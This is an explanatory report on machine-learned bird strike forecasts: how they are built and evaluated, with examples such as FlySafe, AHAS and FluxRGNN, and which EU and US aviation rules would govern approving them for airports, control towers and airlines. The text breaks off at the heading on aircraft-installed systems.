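# Approving machine-learned bird forecasts for use in flight operations

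## How do birds endanger flights, and what could a forecast change?

A bird strike is a collision between an aircraft and a bird. Most strikes cause no damage, but some wreck an engine, and a very few lead to a crash. Strikes by birds and other wildlife killed more than 643 people worldwide in civil and military aviation between 1990 and 2024, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

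Airports mostly manage bird hazards on the ground, by making the airfield unattractive to birds and scaring off those that still come. A bird forecast predicts future bird numbers, positions or collision risk, and a machine-learned forecast does this with a model fitted to past records. Airports, controllers, airlines and air forces could use these forecasts to keep aircraft away from birds. No regulator has written an approval scheme specifically for bird forecasts, so anyone who wants to use one in flight operations has to work from more general rules.

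### What a strike does to an aircraft

The damage depends largely on the energy of the impact, which is half the bird's mass times the square of the impact speed (½mv²). An aircraft flying twice as fast therefore hits the same bird with four times the energy. A 400-gram duck hits with about 1,000 joules at 140 knots, roughly a landing speed, and a 3.6-kilogram bird hits with about 30,000 joules at 250 knots. The tests that engines and airframe parts have to pass use birds weighing from 1.1 to 3.6 kilograms. The FAA found that, among the 33 species US aircraft hit most often in 2024, each extra 100 grams of body mass raised the chance of damage by about one percentage point.

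The main worry is engine damage. A bird that enters a jet engine can bend or break the fan blades at the front and disturb the airflow to the compressor behind them. Usually only one engine is damaged, and airliners can fly on the other. Of 5,522 US bird strikes that damaged engines between 1990 and 2024, 180 damaged two. But few airliners now have more than two engines. In 1965, about 94 percent of US turbine-powered transport aircraft had three or four, and in 2022 only 3 percent did. When geese entered both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York in 2009, the crew had no other engine to use and landed in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

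Two accidents in 2026 show the more usual range of outcomes. In January, an Alaska Airlines Airbus A330 hit several birds after take-off from Cincinnati, lost its left engine and returned safely, according to *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered N5827K operated by Alaska Airlines*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). In July, a fan blade failed on a Ryanair Boeing 737 climbing out of Thessaloniki. Fragments breached the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US accident investigators (NTSB). The Air Current reported that investigators had recovered bird remains but were still examining what part the strike played.

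The rest of the aircraft is mostly tougher, but birds still crack windshields and dent wings. Even a light bird can cause problems if it hits one of the small external sensors that send speed and angle readings to the flight controls. US reports since 1990 include 928 struck pitot tubes, which measure airspeed.

### How often strikes happen, and where

The FAA received reports of 22,372 wildlife strikes from US reporters for 2024, 14 percent more than for 2023. Birds accounted for about 94 percent of the strikes within the country. About 4 percent of the total, or between 800 and 1,000 strikes, caused damage. Worldwide, *Análisis de los choques con fauna silvestre (IBIS) correspondiente al período 2022-2024* (2026), a bulletin from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, counts 214,734 reports over three years, or about 71,500 a year. A third of them, nearly 24,000 a year, came from the European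 and North Atlantic region.

These totals are poor measures of danger. Reporting in the United States is voluntary, as the FAA's *No Fowl Play* notes, and people have become much more diligent about it. At US airports certificated for passenger service, reported strikes per 100,000 movements (take-offs or landings) rose from 12.70 in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, while the rate of damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. Over the same years the average weight of the reported birds fell by 64 percent, so most of the growth probably consists of strikes by small birds that previously went unreported. *UK Reported Birdstrikes 2025*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, similarly warns that more reports at an airport do not imply more risk there. It also separates confirmed strikes, which left remains or damage, from unconfirmed strikes and near misses. Damaging strikes are a better measure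 of danger because damage such as a broken fan blade is hard to overlook, but they are rare, which makes it difficult to test a forecast against them.

For US commercial aircraft, 71 percent of bird strikes occur at or below 500 feet and 92 percent at or below 3,500 feet. Above 500 feet, the number of strikes falls by about a third with each additional 1,000 feet. But strikes above 500 feet cause damage more often, making up 29 percent of all strikes and 46 percent of damaging ones. Since 2000, the rate of damaging strikes at passenger airports has held steady below 1,500 feet but risen above that height. Airfield patrols cannot reach birds that high, so a forecast could help most there. The FAA's long-term goals include bird migration forecasting in airspace management.

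In the US records, 62 percent of strikes happen on arrival and 34 percent on departure, but departures are more dangerous. *Aeroecology meets aviation safety* (van Gasteren, Krijgsveld and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 24 aircraft destroyed between 1968 and 2005, 23 of them during departure. The fan and compressor turn faster then, so a bird does more damage inside the engine. ICAO reports that 71 percent of strikes happen in daylight and 19 percent at night, so a forecast built around night-time migration covers the period with fewer strikes.

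### The Muan accident

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 was approaching Muan International Airport in South Korea. Controllers warned the pilots about birds, and the crew sent a mayday call one minute later, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Jeju air accident caused by bird strike*. The crew broke off the first landing attempt, returned to the runway from the other direction and landed on the aircraft's belly. The aircraft overran the runway, hit an embankment and burned, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Investigators later found feathers and other remains of Baikal teal, a duck of about 400 grams, in both engines.

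The FAA says the crash resulted from the bird ingestion, but the Korean investigation gives reason for more caution. According to a July 2025 update reported by The Filipino Times, the crew shut down the less damaged left engine 19 seconds after the strike, and the right engine still produced enough thrust to fly. The pilots' union called the update misleading because the left engine also contained bird remains and showed signs of a surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow. According to Insurance Journal's (2025) account of the preliminary report, it was also unclear why the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, which would have slowed the aircraft.

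Birds set off the emergency, but how much they contributed to the outcome is still undecided. SBS's *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash* reports that experts told broadcasters the death toll was probably raised by the concrete and earth embankment supporting the localizer, an antenna array that guides aircraft to the runway. In August 2026 police referred seven transport ministry officials to prosecutors on suspicion of issuing false statements that the structure met the rules. The accident board had planned its final report for June 2026, but police were still waiting for its findings in late August, according to 임 (2026), in *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치*.

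At Muan, only a minute passed between the caution about birds and the mayday call, and a crew on approach can do very little with a warning that late. With several hours' notice, staff could have sent out patrols, although nobody has shown that a forecast would have picked out that flock on that morning. Other strikes have also happened after a warning. In ICAO's records for 2016 to 2024, about 137,000 strike reports do not record whether the pilot was warned. Of those that do, 31 percent record a warning. This percentage cannot measure how well warnings work, because the records do not show how many warned flights avoided a strike.

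### Which decisions a forecast could change

What people can do depends on how early they know.

| Lead time | Decision | Who takes it | What the forecast has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three days | Move low-level military training to another day or area | Air force planners | Which days and regions will have heavy migration |
| One to three days | Put more wildlife staff on a shift | Airport's wildlife manager | Which days or nights will be busy at this airport |
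| Hours | Time and place patrols | Airport's wildlife control unit | Which hours, and roughly where |
| Hours | Restrict low flying, or change a route or height | Military authorities, or the crew and its flight planners | Bird density by area, height and hour |
| Minutes | Hold a take-off | Tower controller, who withholds the clearance, or the pilot, who chooses to wait | Whether birds will cross this flight path |
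| Minutes | Continue or abandon an approach | Pilot | Whether a go-around would really avoid the birds |

Air forces have the most experience with the longer lead times. Their jets train fast and low, where the birds are, while airliners pass through those heights in a few minutes. Several European air forces issue BIRDTAMs, which warn military pilots of high bird density in a stated area, height band and period. The scale runs from 1 to 8, with level 5 starting at 10 birds per cubic kilometre and level 8 at 80. National rules restrict or forbid flying at the upper levels. Radar measures current densities, and models that use weather forecasts can predict them 24 to 72 hours ahead. Van Gasteren and colleagues found that bird strikes were on average 45 percent less frequent in countries with avoidance systems. However, the air forces compared also differ in other ways, and the comparison does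 not separate the effects of radar monitoring, forecasts and flying restrictions.

At a civil airport, the obvious use for a forecast is scheduling the wildlife unit's staff. If the forecast is wrong, some staff work an unnecessary shift, or the unit falls back on its usual patrols. Delaying take-offs requires a far more accurate forecast. *Analysis of Risk-Based Operational Bird Strike Prevention* (2021), from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center, tested a system that would advise controllers to hold a departure until dangerous birds had crossed its path. An earlier simulation, which assumed perfect knowledge of where the birds would fly, had prevented over 99 percent of strikes. When the system instead predicted the birds' paths by extending their radar tracks in a straight line, it achieved no adequate safety effect.

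Durban in South Africa is a promising exception. Controllers there can delay departures when millions of wintering swallows cross the runway's extended centre line, which happens twice a day at very predictable times. Few airports have birds that move so regularly.

Crews have fewer options for avoiding birds on arrival than on departure. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, recommends continuing the approach unless the crew can be reasonably confident that a go-around will avoid the birds. A go-around requires high thrust just when an engine may have ingested a bird. For this reason, the Delft and German study did not alter arriving flights.

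### Detection, prediction and the words regulators use

Detection means finding birds that are present now, for instance with a bird radar beside the runway, while prediction means estimating whether birds will be there later. The two can disagree even for the same place and hour. *When can local bird detection radars best complement broad-scale early-warning forecasts* (Colón and Long, 2023) compared a US military warning system with a local bird radar at an airfield in Texas. The two systems agreed strongly overall, but only weakly or moderately in daylight, when most strikes happen. The weather radars used for the warnings detect little of what flies close to the ground.

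A trained model is software that gets its rules from examples. A developer gives it data from many past nights, each with its date, wind and temperature and the number of birds that radar recorded. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those bird counts. The developer can then enter tomorrow's weather forecast and get a bird estimate. An inspector can't check the resulting rule line by line, so confidence has to come largely from the data and the tests.

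Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Certification is narrower. It is an authority's formal finding that a product or organisation meets set requirements. A tool can also come into use by approval, declaration or acceptance, depending on who uses the forecast and for what. People in the trade often say "certified" for all of them, which causes a lot of confusion.

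### An example airport

As an example, an invented airport has 200,000 take-offs and landings and 4 damaging bird strikes a year. Bird density is high for 175 of the year's 8,760 hours, spread over about 22 nights with about eight such hours each. The airport is considering a tool that labels bird density for each of the next 24 hours as "high" or "normal".

All these numbers are assumptions, but the strike rate is plausible. Four damaging strikes in 200,000 movements is 2 per 100,000, somewhat above the 1.46 at US passenger airports in 2024. Estimating the tool's benefit requires a further assumption about how many of the four strikes fall within the 175 hours. It could be a minority, since most strikes happen by day and the dense hours here come at night.

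The tool's format also limits its use. An hourly label can help the wildlife manager staff tonight's shift, but a controller cannot use it to predict whether the aircraft now waiting at the runway will meet a flock, because many aircraft take off safely even in an hour labelled "high".

The percentage of correct labels is also a poor measure of the tool. High-density hours make up only 2 percent of the year, so a program that always printed "normal" would be right 98 percent of the time without ever giving a warning. Two separate figures are more useful. The hit rate is the share of actual high-density hours for which the tool gave a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal hours for which it gave one. The program that always prints "normal" has a false-alarm rate of zero, but its hit rate is also zero.

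## How do learned bird forecasts work, and how accurate are they?

Most learned bird forecasts estimate how many migrating birds will be in the air over a region, from a few hours to a few days ahead. Some newer models also calculate how the birds travel from one radar's area to the next. A smaller number of forecasts cover only the area around an airport, and these predict either the path of a single bird over the next half-minute or the risk of a strike at one airfield. Only the regional forecasts have established users in flight planning, all of them air forces.

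### Turning radar echoes into a forecast

Weather radar picks up birds as well as rain. Software filters the echoes and estimates the number of birds per cubic kilometre at each height. Adding up the estimates across all heights gives the number of birds above each square kilometre of ground. The model learns from years of these estimates, each paired with the date, hour and weather.

Weather helps predict migration because birds choose when to leave. They prefer a tailwind, and when headwinds hold them up for several days, large numbers may set off on the first good night. Kranstauber, Bouten and colleagues built a forecast model for uses such as flight planning. *Ensemble predictions are essential for accurate bird migration forecasts* (2022) reports that the build-up of waiting birds was an important predictor in autumn. The model's inputs, listed in *Dataset for predictive bird migration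 model*, include wind, rain, cloud and the sun's position, as well as the wind in places the birds may be coming from, such as the French coast.

The group averaged the predictions of its ten best models, and the average was more accurate than the individual models. It tested the predictions on single years left out of a ten-year dataset. Leaving out a whole year makes the test fairer because neighbouring hours resemble each other, so a model trained on 10 p.m. and midnight can easily predict 11 p.m. of the same night. A simpler model that used only the season and the time of day did better in spring than in autumn, because spring migration varies less from day to day.

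### FlySafe and the making of a BIRDTAM

FlySafe supplies forecasts of this kind to the Dutch air force. KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, runs it with weather radars in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Mapping busy bird migration airspace* (2026). When the forecast shows heavy migration, the air force can move training flights to quieter times.

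The service began in 2008, and by June 2026 its partners had modernised it with better algorithms and interactive maps. The University of Amsterdam's *FlySafe service to observe bird migration and reduce bird strikes* explains that one page of the public dashboard shows measured migration in five-minute steps and the other shows a forecast for several days ahead. The forecast may cover a smaller area than the measurements. The university's *FlySafe Bird Avoidance Model (FlySafe-BAM)* lists measurements for all three countries but a forecast only for the Netherlands and Belgium.

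Air forces use FlySafe to produce BIRDTAMs. The radar measures bird density, which staff convert to a level on the eight-point scale. The scale is logarithmic, and from level 5 upwards each level starts at twice the density of the one below. A warning covers an area of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, roughly 110 by 70 kilometres over the Netherlands, up to a stated height above the ground.

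According to Van Gasteren and colleagues, staff update the warnings every two to four hours. Belgium and the Netherlands provide the service on working days and can extend it for planned night flights, while Germany issues warnings every day until several hours after sunset. Pilots see the warnings in their digital planning systems, and controllers also broadcast restrictions on the emergency frequency for crews already in the air. Some countries treat levels 5 and 6 as advisory only, while others restrict or forbid flying from level 5.

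A BIRDTAM describes the birds in the air now, so it can disrupt a mission at short notice. A forecast gives planners a chance to avoid such disruption, and air forces have wanted one for decades. Danish researchers built a model in the early 1970s, but nobody put it into operation. Germany was the first country to use one. From 2001 to 2012, the Dutch air force used a regression model fitted to data from two military radars. It then switched to averaging the forecasts of several models.

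Despite this experience, the announcement of the new dashboard gives no accuracy figure for the forecast. It cites the lower strike rate in countries with warning systems, but that rate doesn't measure how often the forecast correctly predicts a busy night. *Forecasting wildlife strike risk for low-altitude aircraft operations* (Follett and McKee, 2025) lists FlySafe's coarse resolution as a drawback.

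### The US Avian Hazard Advisory System

The US Air Force has its own service, the Avian Hazard Advisory System (AHAS), which rates the strike risk on military routes, ranges and airfields as low, moderate or severe. It is less of a forecast than it first appears. What a planner gets depends on how far ahead the flight is, as the Avian Hazard Advisory System's *How to use AHAS* explains:

| Time before the flight | What the risk level comes from |
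|---|---|
| More than 24 hours | The average for that hour and date over the past five years of radar data |
| Less than 24 hours | The higher of that average and a model of soaring birds |
| The current hour | The highest of the average, the soaring-bird model and the latest radar reading |

The model for soaring birds, species such as vultures that glide on rising warm air, needs weather data. The five-year average does not use weather data, so a planner who checks on Monday for a Thursday flight gets the same answer whether the forecast is for a storm or a tailwind for migrating birds. If radar or weather data are missing, the system uses the average instead, and a column in the table shows which source produced each risk level.

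Taking the highest of several values is cautious because it can only raise the hit rate, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. The AHAS guide gives neither rate.

### The US research forecasts

*A continental system for forecasting bird migration* (Van Doren and Horton, 2018) showed that weather could predict migration across a continent. The model used 23 springs of US radar data and 12 input variables, of which temperature was the most important, according to the University of Oxford. It explained up to 81 percent of the variation in migration intensity, and 62 to 76 percent when forecasting one to seven days ahead. BirdCast's *Forecast Maps*, a public service run by US universities, still cites the 2018 paper for its forecast models. Conservation groups ask cities to turn off lights on nights when heavy migration is forecast.

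The share of variation explained, written R², compares a model's errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured number of birds, ŷ is the forecast, and ȳ is the average of the measurements. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Jimenez, Khalighifar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating multi-scale terrestrial and atmospheric predictors enhances nocturnal bird migration forecasts*, built a much more detailed model that predicts bird density three hours after sunset in cells 2.9 kilometres wide. They used gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The data were about 12 million radar estimates from 2,587 nights and 14 radars in the Midwest.

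In tests that left out one year at a time, the model's median R² was 0.56. A version without weather data, using only the date, the time after sunset, the elevation and the distance from the radar, reached 0.29. So about half of what the model explains comes from when and where the measurement was taken. Adding data on forests, farmland and city lights barely helped, while adding the weather 150 kilometres away helped slightly more.

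Those scores rely on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses measurements unavailable in advance. Jimenez and colleagues also tested the model with archived weather forecasts, the kind of data a real user would have. On 20 nights from 2020 and 2021, the median R² was 0.43 with reanalysis and 0.32 with weather forecasts. Individual nights ranged from 0.02 to 0.69. A national version reached 0.54 with weather forecasts, perhaps because differences between distant regions are easier to predict than differences within one region.

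On ten very quiet nights, the median was only 0.09. This matters little for safety, because even a large relative error on a quiet night involves few birds. The drop from 0.43 to 0.32 is more serious. An airport can't have reanalysis data for tomorrow, so anyone assessing a bird forecast needs to know which kind of weather data its developers tested it with.

### Missing the busiest nights

The few hours with the most birds matter most to an airport, and a model can have a good R² and still miss them. The clearest evidence comes from a forecast that the Dutch government uses to decide when to stop offshore wind turbines for migrating birds. Bradarić, Kranstauber and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting nocturnal bird migration for dynamic aeroconservation*, trained the model on five years of data from a bird radar about 23 kilometres off the Dutch coast. It forecasts 48 hours ahead using random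 forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

The model explained 71 percent of the variation and correctly classified more than 80 percent of hours as above or below the threshold for intense migration. But it identified only a small share of the busiest 5 percent of hours. A program that never predicted intense migration would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

Another of the group's measures is easier to relate to decisions: how many hours turbines would have to stop to protect half of the recorded birds. In autumn 2020, half of the birds passed in the 26 busiest hours, but stopping the turbines in the order the model suggested would have taken 83 hours to protect the same number. In spring 2022, the figures were 18 and 37 hours. The forecast is clearly better than picking hours at random, but in autumn it would have required more than three times as many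 hours as perfect foresight. Bradarić and colleagues tested the model with reanalysis data and expect some further error with real weather forecasts.

Kraal, Krijgsveld and colleagues (2023) ran the autumn model with real weather forecasts in *Validation of the bird migration prediction model*. Only one of the ten peak nights recorded by radar in autumn 2022 was among the model's top ten. A team of expert ornithologists, also working from weather forecasts, named eleven nights, which included five of the ten peak nights.

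The test was somewhat unfair to both the model and the experts, because the radar had no usable data on some of the nights for which one or the other predicted a peak. The developers had also trained the model only on October and November, while the test began in mid-August. But the result is poor enough that the Dutch procedure's reliance on experts seems wise. The result is poor partly because peak nights are rare in the training data too. Even at the example airport, which has 22 busy nights a year, five years of records would contain only about 110, spread over many different weather patterns.

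### Following birds from one radar to the next

A model that works only from local weather can predict a busy night at one radar without any information that the birds left another radar's area two hours earlier. FluxRGNN, which University of Amsterdam researchers published in 2022, uses that information. It starts from an equation that physicists use for fluids:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = s

Here ρ is the number of birds in the air per square kilometre, v their velocity, and s the number taking off minus the number landing. In this equation, the number of birds in the air over an area can change only if birds fly in or out, take off, or land.

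Neural networks use the weather, the landscape, the time and recent radar readings to estimate when birds take off and how fast they fly, because nobody can write down exact rules for either. The model then predicts the birds' movement one hour at a time, using each hour's result as the starting point for the next.

*Towards detailed and interpretable hybrid modeling of continental-scale bird migration* (Lippert, Kranstauber and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, FluxRGNN+. The original model could forecast only for the areas around radars. The new one divides the United States into 1,091 hexagons, each 125 to 150 kilometres across, and also forecasts for the gaps between radars. The researchers trained it on the autumns of 2013 to 2018, used 2019 to choose its settings and tested it on 2020 and 2021, with forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. They counted migration as intense above 150 birds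 per square kilometre, roughly the busiest 5 percent of cases.

| Model | Error (birds per km²) | Hit rate for intense migration | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average for each radar | 63.8 | 19% | 32% |
| Boosted trees using local conditions | 47.3 | 44% | 61% |
| FluxRGNN | 31.5 | 55% | 63% |
| FluxRGNN+ | 31.6 | 53% | 64% |

The error in the table is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring makes large misses count for more.

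In this test, the historical average predicted fewer than one in five periods of intense migration. AHAS relies on a similar average for flights more than a day away. Its data and thresholds differ from those in the test, so the figure does not apply to it directly, but the result does show that the date alone is a poor guide to migration on a particular night.

With FluxRGNN+'s hit rate, the tool at the example airport would catch about 93 of the 175 high-density hours a year and miss 82. If 64 percent of its warnings were right, it would also give about 52 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent. A real tool would probably do worse, because Lippert and colleagues used reanalysis weather rather than forecasts. The airport's dense hours also make up only 2 percent of the year, so they are harder to pick out than the busiest 5 percent, and a hexagon covers far more ground than an airport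 and its approach paths.

Modelling the birds' movement helps most where there is no radar nearby, so it would benefit an airport far from the nearest weather radar. When the researchers withheld a radar from training, the error at its location rose by about 10 percent for FluxRGNN+ and 26 percent for the boosted trees. Training on measured flight speeds as well made the predicted speeds more realistic, but it also made the model less likely to predict mass departures.

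Both versions are still research models, with two gaps that matter for aviation. They add up the birds at all heights, so the forecast cannot separate birds at 200 metres from birds at 2,000. Insects contaminate the radar signal by day, so the researchers set daytime densities to zero, which means neither version can forecast birds during the hours when most strikes happen.

### Predicting the path of a single bird

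To hold a single take-off, a controller would need to know where a specific bird or flock will be within the next minute. The Delft and German study found that extending radar tracks in a straight line was not good enough. In *Bird Movement Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks to Prevent Bird Strikes*, Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and Shihab (2023) tried to do better with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

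The researchers trained four versions of a network on a public recording of pigeon movement. The recording has 14,400 positions, one for every second of a four-hour period, which is as many as a single bird would produce. The network uses five minutes of positions to predict the next 30 seconds, about the time a Boeing 737 needs to reach take-off speed. The researchers report a mean error under 100 metres and conclude that short departure delays can prevent strikes.

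The evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. In the first test of the simplest network, the mean error was 74 metres in latitude and 74 metres in longitude, so the predicted position was on average at least 105 metres from the real one. For comparison, a Boeing 737's wingspan is about 36 metres. The recording also has no altitude data, so a bird that appears to cross the runway could be far above the aircraft.

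The comparison with other methods is not very informative either. The researchers compared their networks with a straight line and a curve fitted to the whole training recording. The straight line was off by 5.6 to 14.9 kilometres in latitude, and almost any method that starts from the bird's current position would be more accurate. The pigeon flies at about 18 metres per second in the first seconds of the recording, so even a forecast that it would stay where it is would be wrong by only about 540 metres after half a minute. The researchers did not test the natural alternative, which is to extend the bird's latest speed and direction over 30 seconds.

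The argument for short delays rests on one simulated departure from Cleveland, in which a four-second delay avoids a pigeon. The pigeon's positions were recorded in Tuscany, so the encounter is invented. In four seconds the bird would fly about 70 metres, which is less than the network's average error, so the delay could just as easily put the aircraft in the bird's way. Controllers also could not time a take-off to within four seconds, because some crews start rolling sooner after clearance than others.

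Data from tagged pigeons can show that a network can follow one bird's turns for half a minute when it receives an accurate position every second, but not how well it would predict the movements of a circling gull or a flock of starlings, which move quite differently. The researchers warn that the training data must represent the birds' behaviour, and that accuracy falls when a bird leaves the range of coordinates used in training. An airport would therefore need to train the network on tracks of local birds.

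Those tracks would have to come from radar, because wild birds at an airport do not carry tags. According to the study, a bird radar can follow a bird continuously for only about three to six minutes. A network that needs five minutes of input would often get enough data just as the radar lost the bird, or would not get enough at all.

Other researchers forecast the paths of tagged birds over longer periods. *High-resolution spatiotemporal forecasting of the European crane migration* (2024) tests three models that predict where cranes will go, in steps of 15 minutes to several hours, using GPS positions, flight direction and speed, and wind. Such models could help with a large species that people already track, but they cover only that species.

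None of these track models is ready to guide take-offs. Follett and McKee, summarising simulations from the German Aerospace Center, report that delaying take-offs is feasible only for high-risk strikes, and only if the birds' movement can be predicted reliably.

### Predicting strike risk at an airfield

A model can also predict the risk of a strike directly, without forecasting the birds themselves. In 2025, a model for four US airfields combined an LSTM with boosted trees. It used 12 weather features to predict, hours ahead, whether the risk would be low, moderate or severe, with the levels derived from five years of strike records. Its accuracy was 80 to 93 percent, depending on the airfield. Its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of warnings that were right, was about 80 percent.

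These are the highest scores of any forecast described here, but they are hard to compare with the others. Severe hours are rare, so the training data included extra examples of the rarer levels (oversampling). If the test data were also oversampled, the scores reflect an artificial mix of hours rather than a normal year at the airfield. Overall accuracy also does not show how many of the severe hours the model caught.

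Strike records are a difficult training target because they depend on air traffic and reporting as well as on birds. An hour with many birds and no aircraft produces no strikes, so a model trained on these records could learn the flight schedule instead of bird activity.

The model's developer also asked US government wildlife biologists at airports to rank the factors behind strike risk. The biologists gave more weight to long-term conditions in the surroundings, while the model's predictions depended mainly on short-term weather. Both could be right, since habitat helps explain differences in bird numbers between airports and weather helps explain changes from night to night. The intended uses include mission planning and in-flight route changes, but the model is still at the research stage.

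### What the services disclaim

Services already in use promise much less than the research papers do. KNMI allows anyone to reuse FlySafe's live density data, but its *Bird density* (2026) warns that the software counts every radar echo as birds, including rain. KNMI treats BIRDTAM values of 9 or more, which are above the official scale, as probably not birds. Lighter rain could still look like a dense flock, so an airport that used these data in its own tool would need its own way to handle rain.

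The *Terms and Conditions* of the Avian Hazard Advisory System (AHAS) describe the site's contents as "experimental products and services" and its information as intended for research. Using AHAS can make a collision less likely but will not eliminate the risk, and the US Air Force accepts no liability for strikes. According to the user guide, the model cannot predict the exact movement of birds.

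The same guide still advises pilots not to fly where the risk is severe unless the mission requires it. An air force can follow this advice even though the tool's own terms call it experimental, because it runs the flights, sets its own rules and bears the consequences. A civil airport would have a harder time justifying a delayed flight with such a tool. The FAA would also have to become involved before the system could cover a civil airport, according to the AHAS guide.

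## Who would have to approve such a tool, and under which rules?

Unlike air forces, civil users of a bird forecast must satisfy a regulator, and what that requires depends on where they would use the forecast. An airport's wildlife office could adopt a model by changing its procedures, but showing the same model's forecasts on a built-in cockpit display would require a certified change to the aircraft's design.

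The documents also differ in legal force. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the Basic Regulation, sets the framework for civil aviation. The European Commission fills in the details with further regulations, which bind airports, airlines and air traffic service providers directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes acceptable means of compliance, each describing one way to meet a rule. An organisation may propose a different way if it can show that it meets the rule. In the US, the FAA's regulations in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) are binding, but its advisory circulars mostly are not. ICAO's standards bind countries, which write them into their own law.

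How the rules below would apply to a bird forecast is partly inference.

### At the airport

Annex 14 to the Chicago Convention contains ICAO's standards for airports, including a duty to assess and reduce the wildlife hazard. In the EU, Regulation (EU) 139/2014 places this duty on the airport operator. The operator must assess the hazard on and around the airport and have means and procedures to minimise the risk of collisions. It must also tell the authority if conditions nearby are likely to cause a wildlife problem. The operator chooses the means, so a wildlife manager may use a forecast without anyone approving it as a product.

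The national aviation authority oversees changes to how an airport operates. The airport operator needs prior approval for a change that affects the terms of its certificate or its safety-critical equipment, or that significantly affects its management system. It handles smaller changes itself, under a procedure the authority has already approved. In both cases, it must assess the safety of the change with the other organisations involved and document the evidence.

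Which procedure applies to the example airport depends largely on what staff would do when the tool prints "normal". If they add patrols for a "high" label and change nothing for a "normal" one, a miss leaves the usual patrols in place, and the procedure for smaller changes is probably enough. If the airport also cut patrols in hours labelled "normal" to save money, about 82 high-density hours a year would lose their patrols at FluxRGNN+'s hit rate. An authority would have good reason to treat this as a significant change, although the regulation does not define exactly which changes are significant.

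In the US, 14 CFR 139.337 requires airports certificated for passenger service to act immediately when they detect a wildlife hazard. A forecast does not detect hazards, so it cannot fulfil this duty. If there are geese beside the runway, the airport must act even when the forecast label is "normal".

A US airport must also arrange a wildlife hazard assessment after certain events, for instance when a strike substantially damages an airliner or a bird enters one of its engines. An airport with four damaging strikes a year would almost certainly have needed one. The FAA reviews the assessment and decides whether the airport needs a wildlife hazard management plan. If it does, the FAA must approve the plan before the airport puts it into effect, and the airport must review it at least once a year.

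This plan is the natural place for a forecast. But the FAA would approve the plan as a whole, so a supplier could not fairly advertise the forecast as "FAA approved".

### In the control tower

In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to an air traffic service provider's "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment. A new screen showing bird forecasts changes this system, and so does an instruction to hold take-offs when the screen shows "high". For either change, the provider must notify its authority and assess the safety of the change.

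The authority then decides whether to review the provider's safety argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. If it reviews the change, the provider has to wait for approval. Few providers have ever had to argue that a learned model is safe, so one that wants controllers to act on a bird forecast should expect a review.

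The equipment has rules of its own. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025), a proposal to update the guidance on them, explains that Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 covers the certification and declaration of air traffic equipment, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 the approval of organisations that design or produce it. There are three levels of treatment:

- Equipment for communication between controllers and pilots needs an EASA certificate, as does equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions.
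- Most other communication, navigation and surveillance equipment needs a declaration from an approved design organisation.
- The remaining equipment needs a statement of compliance, which the air traffic service provider can issue itself.

Air traffic control exists to prevent aircraft from colliding with each other, and with obstructions on the parts of the airport where aircraft move. A bird forecast is meant to prevent collisions with birds, so a bird display seems to need only a statement of compliance, if it counts as air traffic equipment at all. The regulation does not settle this, and a supplier would do well to ask EASA before designing the product.

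In the US, the FAA runs the towers at most large airports, so it is both the service provider and the regulator. Changes go through the safety management system of its Air Traffic Organization. A panel works out what could go wrong and rates the risk, and the responsible managers have to accept that risk or reduce it. A separate FAA office oversees the process.

In its controller handbook, the FAA tells controllers to pass on bird activity that a pilot has reported, that the tower has seen, or that radar has shown and a pilot has confirmed. The handbook has no equivalent instruction for birds that a model predicts three hours ahead. An airport that wanted controllers to use a forecast would also need the FAA to change these instructions or issue local ones.

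### At the airline

An airline could use a forecast at the planning desk or on the pilots' tablets. Neither the EU nor the US requires separate approval for software used at the planning desk. EU airlines must manage the risk of using it through the management system that Regulation (EU) 965/2012 requires. US airlines must analyse the risks of new systems and procedures under 14 CFR part 5. On scheduled US domestic flights, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for planning the flight, even when a forecast is wrong.

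The rules are stricter for tablets, which the industry calls electronic flight bags. Applications are classified by the worst effect that a malfunction or misuse could have. Type A applications have no safety effect, while type B applications have at most a minor one and may not replace any equipment or function that the rules require. To use a type B application, an EU commercial airline needs its authority's approval, for which it must show that it has assessed the risks and the interface design and has procedures and training in place. The FAA's advisory circular 120-76 uses the same two types, and the FAA authorises an airline's use of electronic flight bags through the airline's operations specifications.

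A forecast that pilots read before departure would probably be type B, because a wrong "normal" could make a crew less watchful. Bad advice from an application that advised pilots to abandon an approach could send an aircraft through a flock at high thrust, and the effect may well be worse than minor. If so, the application would fit neither type, and its developer would have to take the route for installed equipment.

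### Built into the aircraft

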